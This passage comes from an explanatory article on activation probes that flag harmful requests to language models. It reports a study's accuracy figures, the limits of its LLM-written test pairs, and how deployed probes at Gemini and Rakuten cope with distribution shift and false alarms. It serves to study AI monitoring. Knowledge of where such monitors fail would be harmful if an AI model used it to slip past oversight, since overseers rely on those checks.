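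The activations did contain the distinction, since classifiers trained directly on some of the 70 pairs had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the rest. They still reached 0.93 to 0.98 on two of the other sets. Part of this performance may come from wording, because a word-count classifier trained on the pairs reached 0.955. Language models wrote the requests, and Schwarz was the only person who checked the labels. He cautions that the pairs don't represent ordinary traffic, so false-alarm rates on them don't predict how often a deployed probe would block harmless requests.

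### Probes in deployed systems

Probes built for real products face similar shifts. The Gemini probes that detect cyberattack requests face a shift from short prompts to long ones, and Rakuten's probes face one from synthetic messages to real ones. A probe's threshold should be set on data that resemble the traffic it will handle, and its error rates should be measured on a separate sample of the same kind. That sample should include harmless requests on the topics most likely to cause false alarms, and it has to be large. Three of the five probes in Schwarz's main experiment blocked none of the 250 challenging harmless requests, but he calculates that this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 15,000 of them.
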